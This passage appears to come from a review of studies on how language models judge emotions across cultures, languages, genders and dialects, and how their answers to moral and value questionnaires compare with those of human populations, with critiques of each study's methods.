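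GPT-4 often gave the same answer for every country. For example, when asked how they would feel if their parents arranged a marriage for them without their input, most Americans and Emiratis chose anger, while the majority answer in the other four countries was neutral. GPT-4 chose anger for all six countries, although each prompt included the country where it was supposed to live. It also chose guilt for all six when asked about not tipping a waiter, which Germans and Emiratis felt neutral about.

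The human answers also have problems, especially in Germany, where the majority answer was neutral for 87 percent of the questions. One of these questions was about being accepted as a medical student, and the majority answer in every other country was joy. It is hard to believe that most Germans would feel nothing at this news. Perhaps the German participants understood the neutral option differently or hurried through the task.

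A program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten every model for Germany, where the best model scored 72 percent. It would have scored 58 percent for the Emirates and 50.5 percent for the United States, where the best models scored only 61 and 66 percent. Accuracy on these questions therefore depends heavily on how often a model answers that a situation provokes no emotion.

Belay and colleagues improved on the 2023 experiment by varying the language and the mention of the country separately. GPT-4's accuracy, in percent, was:

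| Country | English, country not named | English, country named | Local language, country not named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 48 | 54 | 27 | 29 |
| Germany | 46 | 51 | 45 | 50 |
| India | 37 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Mexico | 63 | 64 | 64 | 65 |
| United Arab Emirates | 55 | 55 | 46 | 48 |

Naming the country helped a little in most cases. Using the local language made almost no difference for Germany or Mexico, but it lowered GPT-4's score for Ethiopia by more than 20 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did about as well in Amharic as in English, so GPT-4's drop probably comes from its weak Amharic. Ministral 8B, a small model, scored 61 percent on the Emirati questions in English but 6 percent in Arabic. Random guessing would score about 17 percent, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer.

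The paper's text overstates how much naming the country helped. It reports a 21 percent gain for GPT-4 in Hindi, but the paper's tables show 41 percent without the country and 40 percent with it. The researchers suggest writing prompts in English and naming the country. For GPT-4, this works clearly better than prompting in the local language only for Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates.

### CEDAR and situations that divide cultures

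Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Tears or Cheers?*, built a larger benchmark called CEDAR, which contains only situations chosen because they seemed likely to evoke different feelings in different cultures. Their example is a scene with white lanterns. In East Asia, people associate white lanterns with funerals, so the scene suggests mourning. People elsewhere may find it peaceful or even festive. A model could therefore describe the picture accurately and still name the wrong feeling for a Chinese viewer.

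CEDAR covers Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. It has 1,566 items in each language, 400 of them with an image, and the model must choose one of 14 emotions for each item. In one item, you finish your work early and secretly play games at your desk while your colleagues keep working. The correct answer is embarrassment in Japanese and amusement in the other six languages. In another, you enjoy a meal that includes pork, and the correct answer is disgust in Arabic and contentment in the rest.

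At least five native speakers, recruited through the online platform Prolific, labeled each item in each language, and the majority answer counted as correct. As in CuLEmo, if there was no majority, two more people labeled the item.

The researchers tested 17 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average across languages, both on the items without images (47.3 percent) and on those with images (41.1 percent). The table gives the accuracy of three well-known models on the items without images, in percent. The last row is the score a program would get by always giving the most common human answer in each language, calculated from the published label counts.

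| | Arabic | Chinese | English | Hindi | Japanese | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.5 | 43.1 | 57.5 | 51.3 | 36.3 | 53.0 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o | 46.6 | 40.3 | 53.7 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 44.6 | 50.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 61.8 | 44.0 | 29.6 | 33.6 | 38.3 |
| Most common answer | 22.0 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 16.9 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 18.2 |

Most models did far better in English than in Japanese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest English score of any model, but in Japanese it barely beat a program that always answers "embarrassment". Dai and colleagues conclude that models have not adequately learned non-Western emotional norms. The table only partly supports this, since Claude did worse in Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi or Swahili, and GPT-4o's second-best language was Swahili.

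The models also tended to choose high-arousal emotions more often than people did. On the text items, Claude chose unpleasant, high-arousal emotions such as anger and fear 10.6 percentage points more often than people did. GPT-4o instead chose pleasant, high-arousal emotions such as happiness and amusement more often, by 14.2 points. Claude chose anger 2.8 times as often as people did. Models that express too little anger in their writing can apparently still overpredict it in people, although no study has compared the two in the same model.

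Embarrassment probably explains much of the models' difficulty with Japanese. All 17 models chose it less often than people did on the text items, and it was the most common Japanese answer, accounting for 326 of 1,166 items, compared with 166 in English. Choosing it too rarely would therefore lower a model's score about twice as much in Japanese. The researchers class embarrassment as a low-arousal emotion, which is debatable because it can involve blushing and a racing heart. If they had classed it as high-arousal, the models' tendency to choose high-arousal emotions would look weaker, especially in Japanese.

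For two models, the team also varied the language of the prompt, which contains the instructions and the list of emotions, separately from that of the items. Both models generally did best with English prompts. On Japanese items with images, for example, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 44.14 percent with an English prompt and 30.46 percent with a Japanese one.

Dai and colleagues suggest that models may reason through English, or that a matching prompt brings out stereotypes about the culture. They test neither idea directly. Gemma also scored 39.30 percent on the same Japanese items with an Arabic prompt, which is hard to explain by an advantage for English alone. The Japanese prompt itself may have lowered the score. For instance, its list of labels translates "amusement" as *tanoshimi*, which can also mean enjoyment or something to look forward to. A model could understand a Japanese person's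 feelings well and still lose points because translation changed what the labels mean.

### How the choice of situations affects the scores

CEDAR tests models on scenes chosen because models' answers differed between languages, so its low scores don't mean that models misjudge people's feelings more than half the time in ordinary life. The researchers started with about 42,000 short scenes, which GPT-4.5 wrote from existing collections of cultural facts and situations. After some basic filtering, they asked GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as native speakers of each language. They kept a scene if at least two of the models agreed within each language but the answers differed between languages. They then picked the scenes with the widest differences from groups of similar scenes.

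People supplied the final labels, but models' answers determined which situations were included in the test, and Claude and Gemini were also among the models tested. The filter would exclude any situation for which the models wrongly predicted that everyone would feel the same, which is the mistake GPT-4 made about arranged marriage. It would also let in situations for which the models predicted a cultural difference that people don't feel, or gave answers that changed between languages for no good reason. Choosing situations on which models are erratic is likely to produce low scores.

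Another problem is that a scene can be translated accurately and still describe a life unfamiliar to the person reading it. The team translated all the source material into English, wrote the scenes in English without naming any country, and then translated them into the other six languages. Native speakers checked the translations and rated the accuracy of a sample of 100 at 9.16 out of 10. But in one scene, a mother asks her child to give up various lessons because of cram school, which is an ordinary part of childhood in Japan. A Swahili speaker may have to imagine being a foreigner to answer, and a scene written in Swahili from the start would probably be about something else.

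The majority vote also hides disagreement within each language group. Of the 8,162 text items across the seven languages, 6,477 had a valid minority answer, so on about four items in five, at least one native speaker gave an answer that counts as wrong. The researchers report that two additional native speakers per language agreed strongly with the final labels. Most items could still have a lone dissenter, who isn't necessarily mistaken about their own feelings.

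To allow for this, the researchers retested four models on the text items, accepting either of the two most common human answers and using a different measure, an F1 score averaged over the emotions. GPT-4o still did much better in English (0.76) than in Japanese (0.59). Claude scored 0.63 in English and 0.58 in Japanese, so most of its large gap had disappeared. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but many of Claude's "wrong" Japanese answers may have been ones that a good number of Japanese speakers also gave. Claude's Swahili score remained low, at 0.36.

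### Conversations rewritten for Korea

Lee, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual, Not Multicultural*, tried to avoid literal translation by rewriting 1,280 English conversations to suit Korean life. The conversations came from EmpatheticDialogues, a standard collection in which people talk about emotional experiences, and the researchers left out those too closely tied to America. They note that an American might tell someone on their birthday, "I hope you get lots of gifts!", while a Korean might ask whether the person had seaweed soup that morning, a birthday tradition. A model that took this as a question about breakfast would miss the kindness in it.

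They also wrote 80 conversations about two emotions with no direct English equivalent. *Jeong* is an attachment that grows through shared experience and mutual care, and *han* combines suffering, resilience and unfulfilled longing. The complete benchmark, KoED, has 1,360 conversations.

Excluding the Korean emotions jeong and han, five models identified the emotion correctly in an average of 36.84 percent of the English conversations and 32.69 percent of the Korean ones. All five did worse in Korean. Recognition of jeong and han was close to zero when the models were given the two words without definitions. With definitions from a Korean dictionary, the highest rates were 17.7 percent for jeong and 13.5 percent for han.

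Four native speakers also rated the models' replies in the Korean conversations. On cultural appropriateness, EXAONE 3.0, a small model that the Korean company LG trained on a large amount of Korean text, scored 3.71 out of 5. Llama 3.1, of similar size, scored 2.94, and small models from Mistral and Alibaba scored just over 2. Lee and colleagues argue that EXAONE gained cultural knowledge from its training text as well as better Korean.

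However, their scale for cultural appropriateness also covers grammar, so clumsy Korean would lower the score. EXAONE also beat the other small models on the four remaining measures, such as how well a reply interpreted the speaker's situation. But its lead over Llama was largest on cultural appropriateness, which gives some support to the cultural explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model with no special focus on Korea, scored 4.64, so a model doesn't have to specialize in a culture to do well on this measure. The researchers acknowledge that comparing an English benchmark with a Korean one mixes the effects of language and culture.

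### Newer tests of language and culture

*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage for English in a test with much better human data. It used an earlier psychological study in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express 12 emotions in four everyday situations. The psychologists compared engaging emotions, such as friendly feelings and guilt, which tie people to one another, with disengaging emotions, such as pride and anger, which assert the individual. Latin Americans expressed the engaging emotions more strongly than the disengaging ones, and European Americans did the reverse.

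The researchers put the same questions to six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, and told them to answer as people from each group. All six expressed engaging emotions more strongly, whichever group they answered as. This was wrong for European Americans, even though English-language training text should contain plenty of writing by them. Three of the six also made European Americans more expressive overall than Latin Americans, the opposite of the human data. Each model's answers to a question barely varied between attempts, and a setting that makes output more random hardly changed this.

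The Latin American prompts were in Spanish, as in the human study. When the researchers switched them to English, every model's results came closer to the human pattern. Each model gained a point for every human finding it reproduced and lost one for every finding it reversed. Gemini rose from 2 to 6, and GPT-4o mini from 3 to 6. The researchers conclude that the models can better use their knowledge of Latin Americans in English. The models may instead use the rating scale differently in Spanish, which would distort any comparison with answers in English.

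*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that language can affect ratings in this way. The study asked GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, how often they would ideally like to feel each of 39 states. In human studies, Americans want more excitement than Chinese people do, and Chinese people want more calm. English prompts produced higher ratings than Chinese prompts for both excitement and calm. Together, these results look more like a general rise in how much the models claimed to want pleasant feelings than the shift toward American preferences that the excitement ratings alone would suggest.

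Researchers would have to vary the language and the named country independently, as the CuLEmo team did, to separate these effects in current models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) does this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it tests individualism and collectivism rather than emotion. None of the emotion tests described here includes a model released in 2026, so it is not yet known whether the newest models still do worse when asked in a culture's own language.

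## How well models recognize the emotion behind people's own words

In CuLEmo and CEDAR, people said how they would feel in situations that someone else had made up. In other studies, a model has to name the emotion behind something a person wrote, such as a tweet or an account of a quarrel. The correct answer can come from the writer, who reports the emotion, or from readers, who say what the text seems to express. These answers often differ, so a model can do well when judged against one and badly when judged against the other.

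### Writers' reports and readers' labels

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, measured how far readers' labels differ from writers' own. They recruited 123 American social media users, who submitted 729 of their own recent posts and marked the emotions they had expressed in each, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". Six other people labeled each post. Three shared the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. The similar readers identified an average of 29 percent of the emotions the writers marked, and the others identified 24 percent.

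Readers can also underestimate writers' emotions. *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents* (2022) found this tendency, especially for anger and trust, when it compared writers' and readers' labels on Japanese posts. Readers also often disagree with each other. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), five people labeled posts from Vent, a social network where users tag their own emotions, and on average only 1.8 of them chose the most popular label.

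A writer's own report is better evidence of what they felt than a reader's guess, although it depends on their memory, their vocabulary and how much they are willing to admit. But the text may not show the emotion. If someone writes "My brother came to dinner" and reports shame, no reader could guess it. A model's low score is therefore hard to interpret unless people have been tested on the same texts.

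Readers' labels show how a text comes across to a particular audience, which is what matters for predicting whether a post will upset people. They are weaker evidence of what the writer felt. If display rules, the social norms about showing emotion, lead a writer to hide anger, readers may label the post calm. If the readers share a prejudice, a model with the same prejudice will score higher against their labels.

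### Emotional events from 15 countries

The best-known collection of people's reports of their own emotions from many countries is ISEAR, the International Survey on Emotion Antecedents and Reactions. Almost 3,000 students from 37 countries described situations in which they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. Turdubaeva and Lee took their 5,250 student reports from this survey, drawing 50 per emotion from each of 15 countries with enough usable data.

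Six models released in 2024 each labeled every event 15 times, with a prompt that assigned them a different nationality each time. This produced 472,500 attributions. The models had to choose one of the seven emotions, so random guessing would be right about 14 percent of the time.

The assigned nationality hardly affected accuracy. GPT-4o's average ranged from 72 percent when it was assigned Finland or Malawi to 75 percent when it was assigned Bulgaria, China, Spain or the United States. Accuracy varied much more with the writer's country. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on events from seven of the countries, averaged over the 15 assigned nationalities.

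| Writer's country | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 62 | 63 | 59 | 58 | 55 | 46 |
| Zambia | 69 | 69 | 68 | 66 | 69 | 60 |
| Sweden | 69 | 71 | 69 | 68 | 67 | 61 |
| United States | 73 | 71 | 73 | 68 | 67 | 61 |
| India | 78 | 80 | 75 | 69 | 76 | 72 |
| Malawi | 80 | 81 | 73 | 64 | 78 | 75 |
| Austria | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 73 | 65 |

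Chinese events were the hardest for all six models. Turdubaeva and Lee describe Zambian events as similarly difficult, but GPT-4o did as well on those as on Swedish ones. Every model did better on Indian events than on American ones, and four did 7 to 14 points better on Malawian events than on American ones, so the results don't show a general Western advantage.

Asking a model to answer as someone of the writer's nationality sometimes helped. GPT-4o scored 67 percent on Chinese events when it answered as a Chinese person, its best result on them. But Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 52 percent on the same events when it answered as a Chinese person, its lowest score under any nationality. In a separate test, telling DeepSeek the writer's country changed its average accuracy for each country by at most about one percentage point.

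### Guilt, shame and too much sadness

The models recognized joy and fear well, but they often confused guilt with shame. Which one they mistook for the other depended on the model. GPT-4o recognized 81 percent of the events that made people feel guilt and 55 percent of those that made them feel shame, while Claude recognized 47 percent and 79 percent.

Models also tended to label anger, disgust and shame as sadness. GPT-4o recognized 89 percent of the sad events, but 44 percent of the events it called sad were about another emotion. These figures imply that it chose sadness about 1.6 times as often as the writers did, and anger about 0.6 times as often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose anger about as often as the writers did. On the CEDAR benchmark, a later Claude model chose anger far too often, so models in general do not consistently choose anger too often or too rarely.

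Turdubaeva and Lee argue that the mistakes on Chinese events show a loss of cultural meaning. One student was angry that South Korea had won more gold medals than China, and another felt disgust at seeing girls "dressed up like Americans". GPT-4o answered "joy" for both events under all five nationalities the paper shows.

None of those five nationalities was Chinese, though, and the prompt asks what "you" would feel. An Australian might well feel no anger about South Korea's medals, but GPT-4o's answer counts as wrong because the researchers compare every nationality's answer with the Chinese student's report. A better example is the student who was sexually assaulted on a bus while other passengers laughed. The student reported anger, but GPT-4o answered fear, sadness or shame. Any of these would be understandable, but a reply that addressed only shame could hurt someone who was furious.

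Some descriptions would probably confuse human readers too. A student who wrote "I kicked the chair in the classroom to express my anger" was describing a time they felt guilty, but GPT-4o answered "anger". The survey produces examples like this because the students already knew which emotion they were describing and didn't have to make it clear in the text.

No human readers labeled the same events, so we don't know whether 62 percent is a poor score on the Chinese events or whether those events are harder for everyone. Their descriptions may be shorter, for instance, or the translation into English may have removed more of the feeling.

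The paper also reports that F1 scores differed much more between nationalities than accuracy did, and treats this as evidence of hidden bias. But most of the F1 scores are between 0.04 and 0.31, which is implausibly low for models that are right about 70 percent of the time. This is probably because models sometimes answered with words outside the list, such as "frustration". If the calculation treats each of these words as another emotion that the model never gets right, a few of them will pull the average toward zero.

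The data have other limits. The writers were students in the 1990s, and they may not have resembled other people in their countries then, let alone now. All the texts are in English, although many students wrote in another language. The prompts define each nationality only by the name of a country, without specifying religion, class or region. The survey is public and well known, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

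### Emotions that people named on Reddit

Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Fluent but Unfeeling*, criticize ISEAR for limiting people to seven emotions chosen in advance. They instead collected about 33,700 posts from 6,930 Reddit forums in which people had named an emotion without being asked, using phrases such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word. The posts contained 251 different emotion words. The researchers hid the emotion word in each post and asked fourteen models to fill it in.

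GPT-4o supplied the writer's exact word 31 percent of the time. Including four similar posts with their answers in the prompt raised this to 36 percent. Asking models to reason step by step didn't help GPT-4o and made most of the others worse.

An exact match is a strict test, since "furious" would count as wrong if the writer had put "angry". The researchers therefore also compared words by which of Plutchik's eight primary emotions people associate with them and whether people consider them positive or negative. "Angry" and "furious" are identical on this measure. GPT-4o's answers matched the writers' words on all of these attributes 39 percent of the time, or 44 percent when given similar examples.

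RoBERTa, a small model from 2019 trained to fill in missing words, did slightly better than GPT-4o on exact words when neither was given examples. This suggests that the exact-word score depends heavily on knowing which word people usually put in such a sentence, and perhaps less on understanding the writer's situation.

People often described themselves as happy, scared, sad, tired or embarrassed. In their wrong answers, the best models overused "anxious", "overwhelmed", "frustrated", "grateful" and "relieved". They also tended to choose milder words, such as "afraid" where the writer had put "terrified". Models similarly lose intensity when they continue other people's posts, but here they are only describing a feeling that someone else has expressed.

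Three emotion researchers then looked at 213 cases where GPT-4o's best answer differed from the writer's word on the broader measure. They didn't know which word was whose. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word 97 times and the writer's 89 times. They judged both equally good 5 times and had no majority in the other 22 cases. All three made the same choice in only 36 percent of cases.

Many of GPT-4o's "errors" were therefore plausible to a well-informed reader, but this doesn't mean that GPT-4o knew better than the writers how they felt. The experts often chose GPT-4o's words because they fit the definition of an emotion or seemed more specific, and chose the writers' words because they fit the rest of the post. A label that convinces a psychologist can still understate what the writer felt, as when a model describes a terrified person as afraid.

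The test reveals little about culture, because the researchers don't know where the writers lived.

### Angry men and sad women

Mistakes that mostly affect one group may not show up in an average score. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) asked five older models what they would feel in each of 7,586 ISEAR events, first as a man and then as a woman. The models were GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three versions of Llama 2.

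For the same events, the models chose anger a total of 13,173 times when answering as men and 7,042 times when answering as women. They chose sadness 6,886 times as men and 10,635 times as women. The difference was largest in the Llama 2 family, whose biggest model chose anger five times as often when it answered as a man. Mistral 7B showed the smallest differences, followed by GPT-4.

One of the events, "When I had a serious argument with a dear person", was described by a woman who reported feeling anger. The smallest Llama 2 model's answer was anger when it responded as a man, with the explanation that its "natural instinct" would be to defend itself, and "a deep sense of sadness" when it responded as a woman.

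To find out whether the pattern reflects real differences between men and women, the researchers compared Llama 2 13B's answers with the emotions in the survey. Answering as a man, the model recognized 93 percent of the angry events, but only about half of the events it labeled angry really were. Answering as a woman, it recognized 49 percent of the angry events and nearly all the sad ones, but more than half of its "sadness" answers were wrong.

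Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce a stereotype rather than people's experience. The survey can't fully settle this because all participants were asked for an example of each emotion, so men and women reported about equal amounts of anger, however often they get angry in daily life. Still, telling the model it was a woman made it miss the anger in half of the events that had made people angry, which is a serious fault even if men do get angry more often.

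Gender changed the models' answers much more clearly than nationality changed their accuracy in the 15-country study. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tests used mostly different models and a model's accuracy can stay the same while its mistakes change. Researchers would need to repeat the gender test on newer models to learn whether the stereotype has weakened.

### Anger read into African American English

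Models can also misread people who haven't stated their identity, because of how they write. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied tweets posted in Los Angeles between 2010 and 2014. They scored each tweet for features of African American Vernacular English, such as the "be" in "I be out every Friday", which marks a habit. They collected emotion labels for 875 tweets, about half of which had many of these features. Only African American speakers of the dialect supplied the final labels for that half.

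SpanEmo, the classifier that He and colleagues used, wrongly detected anger in 25 percent of the non-angry tweets with few dialect features and 60 percent of those with many. GPT-4o mini was more accurate overall, but it made this mistake 2.8 times as often on tweets with many dialect features as on those with few. It also missed joy four times as often in the tweets with many, although it rarely missed joy in either group.

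Swearing explains part of the problem. In the dialect, a swear word can be a pronoun or an intensifier, as in "some random-ass bar". When tweets were labeled for emotion, the labels from models and from people who didn't speak the dialect depended more on such words than the dialect speakers' labels did. For joy, anger and disgust, the better models agreed more with the outsiders than with the dialect speakers.

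This could have affected He and colleagues' comparison of people's tweets with model-written ones. If some of the human tweets were in African American English and few of the model-written ones were, SpanEmo would have exaggerated how angry people were compared with models. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. It is probably smaller than the 60 percent figure suggests, because Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present whenever its score reached 0.05, while He and colleagues averaged the scores. Studies that used other methods also found that model-written text lacks anger, so SpanEmo can't be the whole explanation.

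Only three people labeled the dialect tweets, usually two per tweet, and none of them had written the tweets. But they tended to see more anger than other readers did, which should have made false detections of anger less likely. The difference in false detections is therefore hard to attribute to the choice of labelers.

More varied training text helped only slightly. Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini trained further on community publications and oral histories, made the false-anger mistake 2.6 times as often on the dialect tweets, compared with 2.8 times for the original.

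### Models as annotators in many languages

Despite these faults, psychologists increasingly use models to label text, because counting emotional words from a dictionary is often inaccurate and paying people to read thousands of posts is slow. Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024) found in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* that GPT could accurately detect several psychological characteristics of text in 12 languages. It needed only simple prompts and no extra training, and was also effective in several less widely spoken languages.

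Human annotators supplied the correct answers in that study, so it shows that GPT can read a text much as they do. The study of American social media users compared models and human readers with the writers themselves. Li and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models identified 50 percent of the writers' emotions, far more than either group of readers did. About 38 percent of the models' labels were correct, which was similar to the human readers' rate.

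Majority voting may explain part of this lead, because it discards any emotion that only one of three readers noticed, and the models agreed with one another more than people did. Human readers from the writer's own group did at least as well as the models on grief, sadness and curiosity. Still, a model is probably no worse than a typical stranger at recognizing what an American meant to express in a post. Adding the writer's age, gender and race to the prompt improved the models' labels only slightly.

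An earlier experiment with Vent posts suggests a limit on how far better training can help. A model trained on writers' own labels predicted those labels better than human readers did, but its predictions matched the readers' labels (F1 of 0.246) better than the writers' (0.181). It had apparently learned the part of an emotion that is visible in the text, which readers can also see.

Using labels to compare languages is harder than labeling text within one language. *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages* (Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues, 2025) shows why, though it analyzes human labels and doesn't test any models. In its collection of social media posts and news headlines, 55 percent of the Nigerian Pidgin texts were labeled negative, compared with 9 percent of the isiXhosa ones. Labels differed widely even between isiXhosa and isiZulu, which are closely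 related. Two-thirds of the isiXhosa texts were labeled positive, while 72 percent of the isiZulu texts were labeled neutral.

The difference between the isiXhosa and isiZulu texts does not show that isiXhosa speakers are cheerful and isiZulu speakers reserved. Headlines tend to be neutral, so the mix of sources affects the result, although Ahmad and colleagues say both sets of texts came from the same source and call the difference surprising. They also count surprise as positive, even though it appeared with sadness about twice as often as with joy. A model that labeled most texts neutral would score well in isiZulu and poorly in isiXhosa, even if it recognized emotion no better in isiZulu.

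Researchers can reduce these risks by checking a model against human labels before relying on it. *Validating the use of large language models for psychological text classification* describes one such check, which used a third of each hand-labeled collection to develop prompts and the remaining two-thirds to test the final prompts. To compare languages or dialects, researchers would have to run the check separately in each one, with labels from people who speak it. Otherwise, a good average could hide a model's tendency to mislabel one community's jokes as anger.

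## Moral questionnaires and value surveys given to models

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask a model for moral views directly, whereas labeling a post tests whether the model can recognize what someone else expressed. Psychologists and pollsters have already asked people in dozens of countries the same questions, so researchers can compare the model's answers with theirs and see whose are closest.

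### From one question to a distance

In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) gave all 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and to PaLM, an early Google model. One of the authority items asks respondents to rate, from 0 to 5, how much they agree that as a soldier they would obey an order they disagreed with because it was their duty. The researchers asked each question 50 times, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The prompt included an example rating, which they varied in case the model copied it.

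Suppose a model answers 3 to the soldier item 32 times and 4 the other 18 times. Abdulhai and colleagues keep the most common answer, 3, and combine it with the answers to the other authority items to get an authority score. Once they have a score for each foundation, they calculate the distance from a human group:

distance = Σ |m − h|

Here m is the model's score on a foundation, h is the group's average score, and the sum runs over the five foundations. If the model scores 2.8 on authority and the group averages 3.3, authority adds 0.5 to the distance. Identical profiles have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 25.

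Keeping only the most common answer discards information, since a model that splits 26 to 24 between two answers looks the same as one that gives the same answer every time. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, instead averages ten answers to each question. For models whose developers reveal the probability of each answer, he weights the three most likely ratings by their probabilities. With any of these methods, some group will be nearest to the model, even if its answers aren't much like any group's.

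### Which countries come nearest

Research in this area follows the approach of two studies from 2023. Santurkar and colleagues used polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and found that models' opinions disproportionately matched those of liberal, college-educated Americans. Durmus and colleagues compared countries, using Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey, which covers attitudes to family, religion, politics and morality. They found that models underrepresented views from outside the West. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) summarizes both studies and takes its questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection, which has 353 World Values Survey items with answers from up to 90 countries.

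Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave GPT the World Values Survey and sampled 1,000 answers to each question, about as many as a national survey would collect. They compared these with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of countries that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the countries whose answers differed most from GPT's.

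The team then measured how closely GPT's answers tracked each country's average answers, and compared this with the country's cultural distance from the United States. Across the 49 countries with data, the correlation was -0.70, so GPT resembled people less the further their culture was from America's. Atari and colleagues think the most likely cause is that people in WEIRD societies wrote most of the training text. However, GPT's resemblance to a country correlated even more strongly with the country's income per person and its score on the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for each). Culturally distant countries are often poorer and have fewer people online, and these correlations can't separate the effects of culture, wealth and internet access.

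Later studies of GPT models had similar results. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* examined five versions released between 2020 and 2024. All five gave answers like those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to Pourdavood, although the comparison used only ten questions. Of the five models in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came closest to WEIRD values and BLOOM was the least WEIRD. The study attributes this to BLOOM's training in many languages. But BLOOM is also a weaker model, and more erratic answers could also explain the result.

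Pourdavood tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. He chose 55 questions on which countries disagree most, about subjects such as homosexuality, religion, gender roles and military rule, and put each one to Claude in two forms. In the survey form, Claude answered each question five times by picking a rating. In the advice form, someone asked for help with a problem that raised the same issue. For the question about homosexuality, a father from a traditional family says his 19-year-old son has just come out as gay and asks what to do. Claude Sonnet 4 also converted each piece of advice into a rating on the survey's scale. A human coder who checked 40 of these ratings agreed closely with them.

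In the survey form, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with those from Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84), and least with those from Libya (0.28) and Pakistan (0.29). The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77.

These results agree with the GPT studies about the region but not about the United States. The choice of questions may explain the difference. *Which Humans?* used 262 variables from across the survey, while Pourdavood selected divisive moral and religious questions, on which Americans tend to be more traditional than northern Europeans. The studies also used different models, and nobody has asked both models both sets of questions.

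On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's rating was outside the range of the 90 countries' averages. Pourdavood concludes that Claude holds positions that no human population holds. But a national average combines many people's answers, while Claude's rating is more like one person's. For example, Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, and the highest national average was 9.02. More than half of the people in that country must have answered 9 or 10 to produce that average. Many individuals would also fall outside the range of national averages. Claude's answers do vary less than a population's, since it gave the same rating all five times on 40 of the 47 questions.

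Pourdavood thinks these positions probably come from Claude's constitution, the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. Several of the principles favor the response that is least discriminatory or most supportive of equality, and a model that follows them literally would choose the end of a scale. This is plausible, but the study didn't give the 55 questions to a version of Claude trained without a constitution or to any other company's model.

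### Liberal or conservative?

Studies that compare models with American political groups disagree about which side the models resemble. Abdulhai and colleagues found that when the prompt didn't mention politics, DaVinci2, a version of GPT-3, was nearest to conservatives among a set of anonymous online volunteers. Its distance was 1.23 from conservatives, 1.48 from moderates and 4.03 from liberals. PaLM was nearest to conservative South Korean students, at 0.90, and almost as near to moderate ones, at 0.93. PaLM very probably didn't learn its answers from Korean students, so the group nearest to a model isn't necessarily the source of its answers.

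The questionnaire itself may make models look conservative. Conservatives give all five foundations fairly similar weight, so a model that mildly agrees with everything will score close to them, whatever its political views. DaVinci2's scores were fairly even across the foundations.

*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this explanation. The researchers gave statements from moral foundations research to four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the models agreed more strongly than both liberals and conservatives did on all five foundations. The researchers conclude that the models match neither group, and say that models may just tend to agree with statements. Adding up the gaps between the models and each group, as Abdulhai and colleagues do, gives 4.4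 for liberals and 3.5 for conservatives, so by that measure these models would also count as conservative. Adding statements that reject authority or loyalty would help show whether a model endorses these values or just agrees with any statement it is given.

Kirgis gave 116 Moral Foundations Vignettes to 21 models from six companies. Each vignette describes someone doing something wrong, and the models rated how wrong it was from 0 to 4. In one vignette, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample.

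The models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less serious. A general tendency to agree or to condemn can't explain this liberal pattern, because the gaps go in both directions. The largest gap was on loyalty. Kirgis suggests that loyalty in these vignettes often conflicts with honesty, which developers train models to value. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) similarly describes models as inclined to avoid harm and often to put fairness first.

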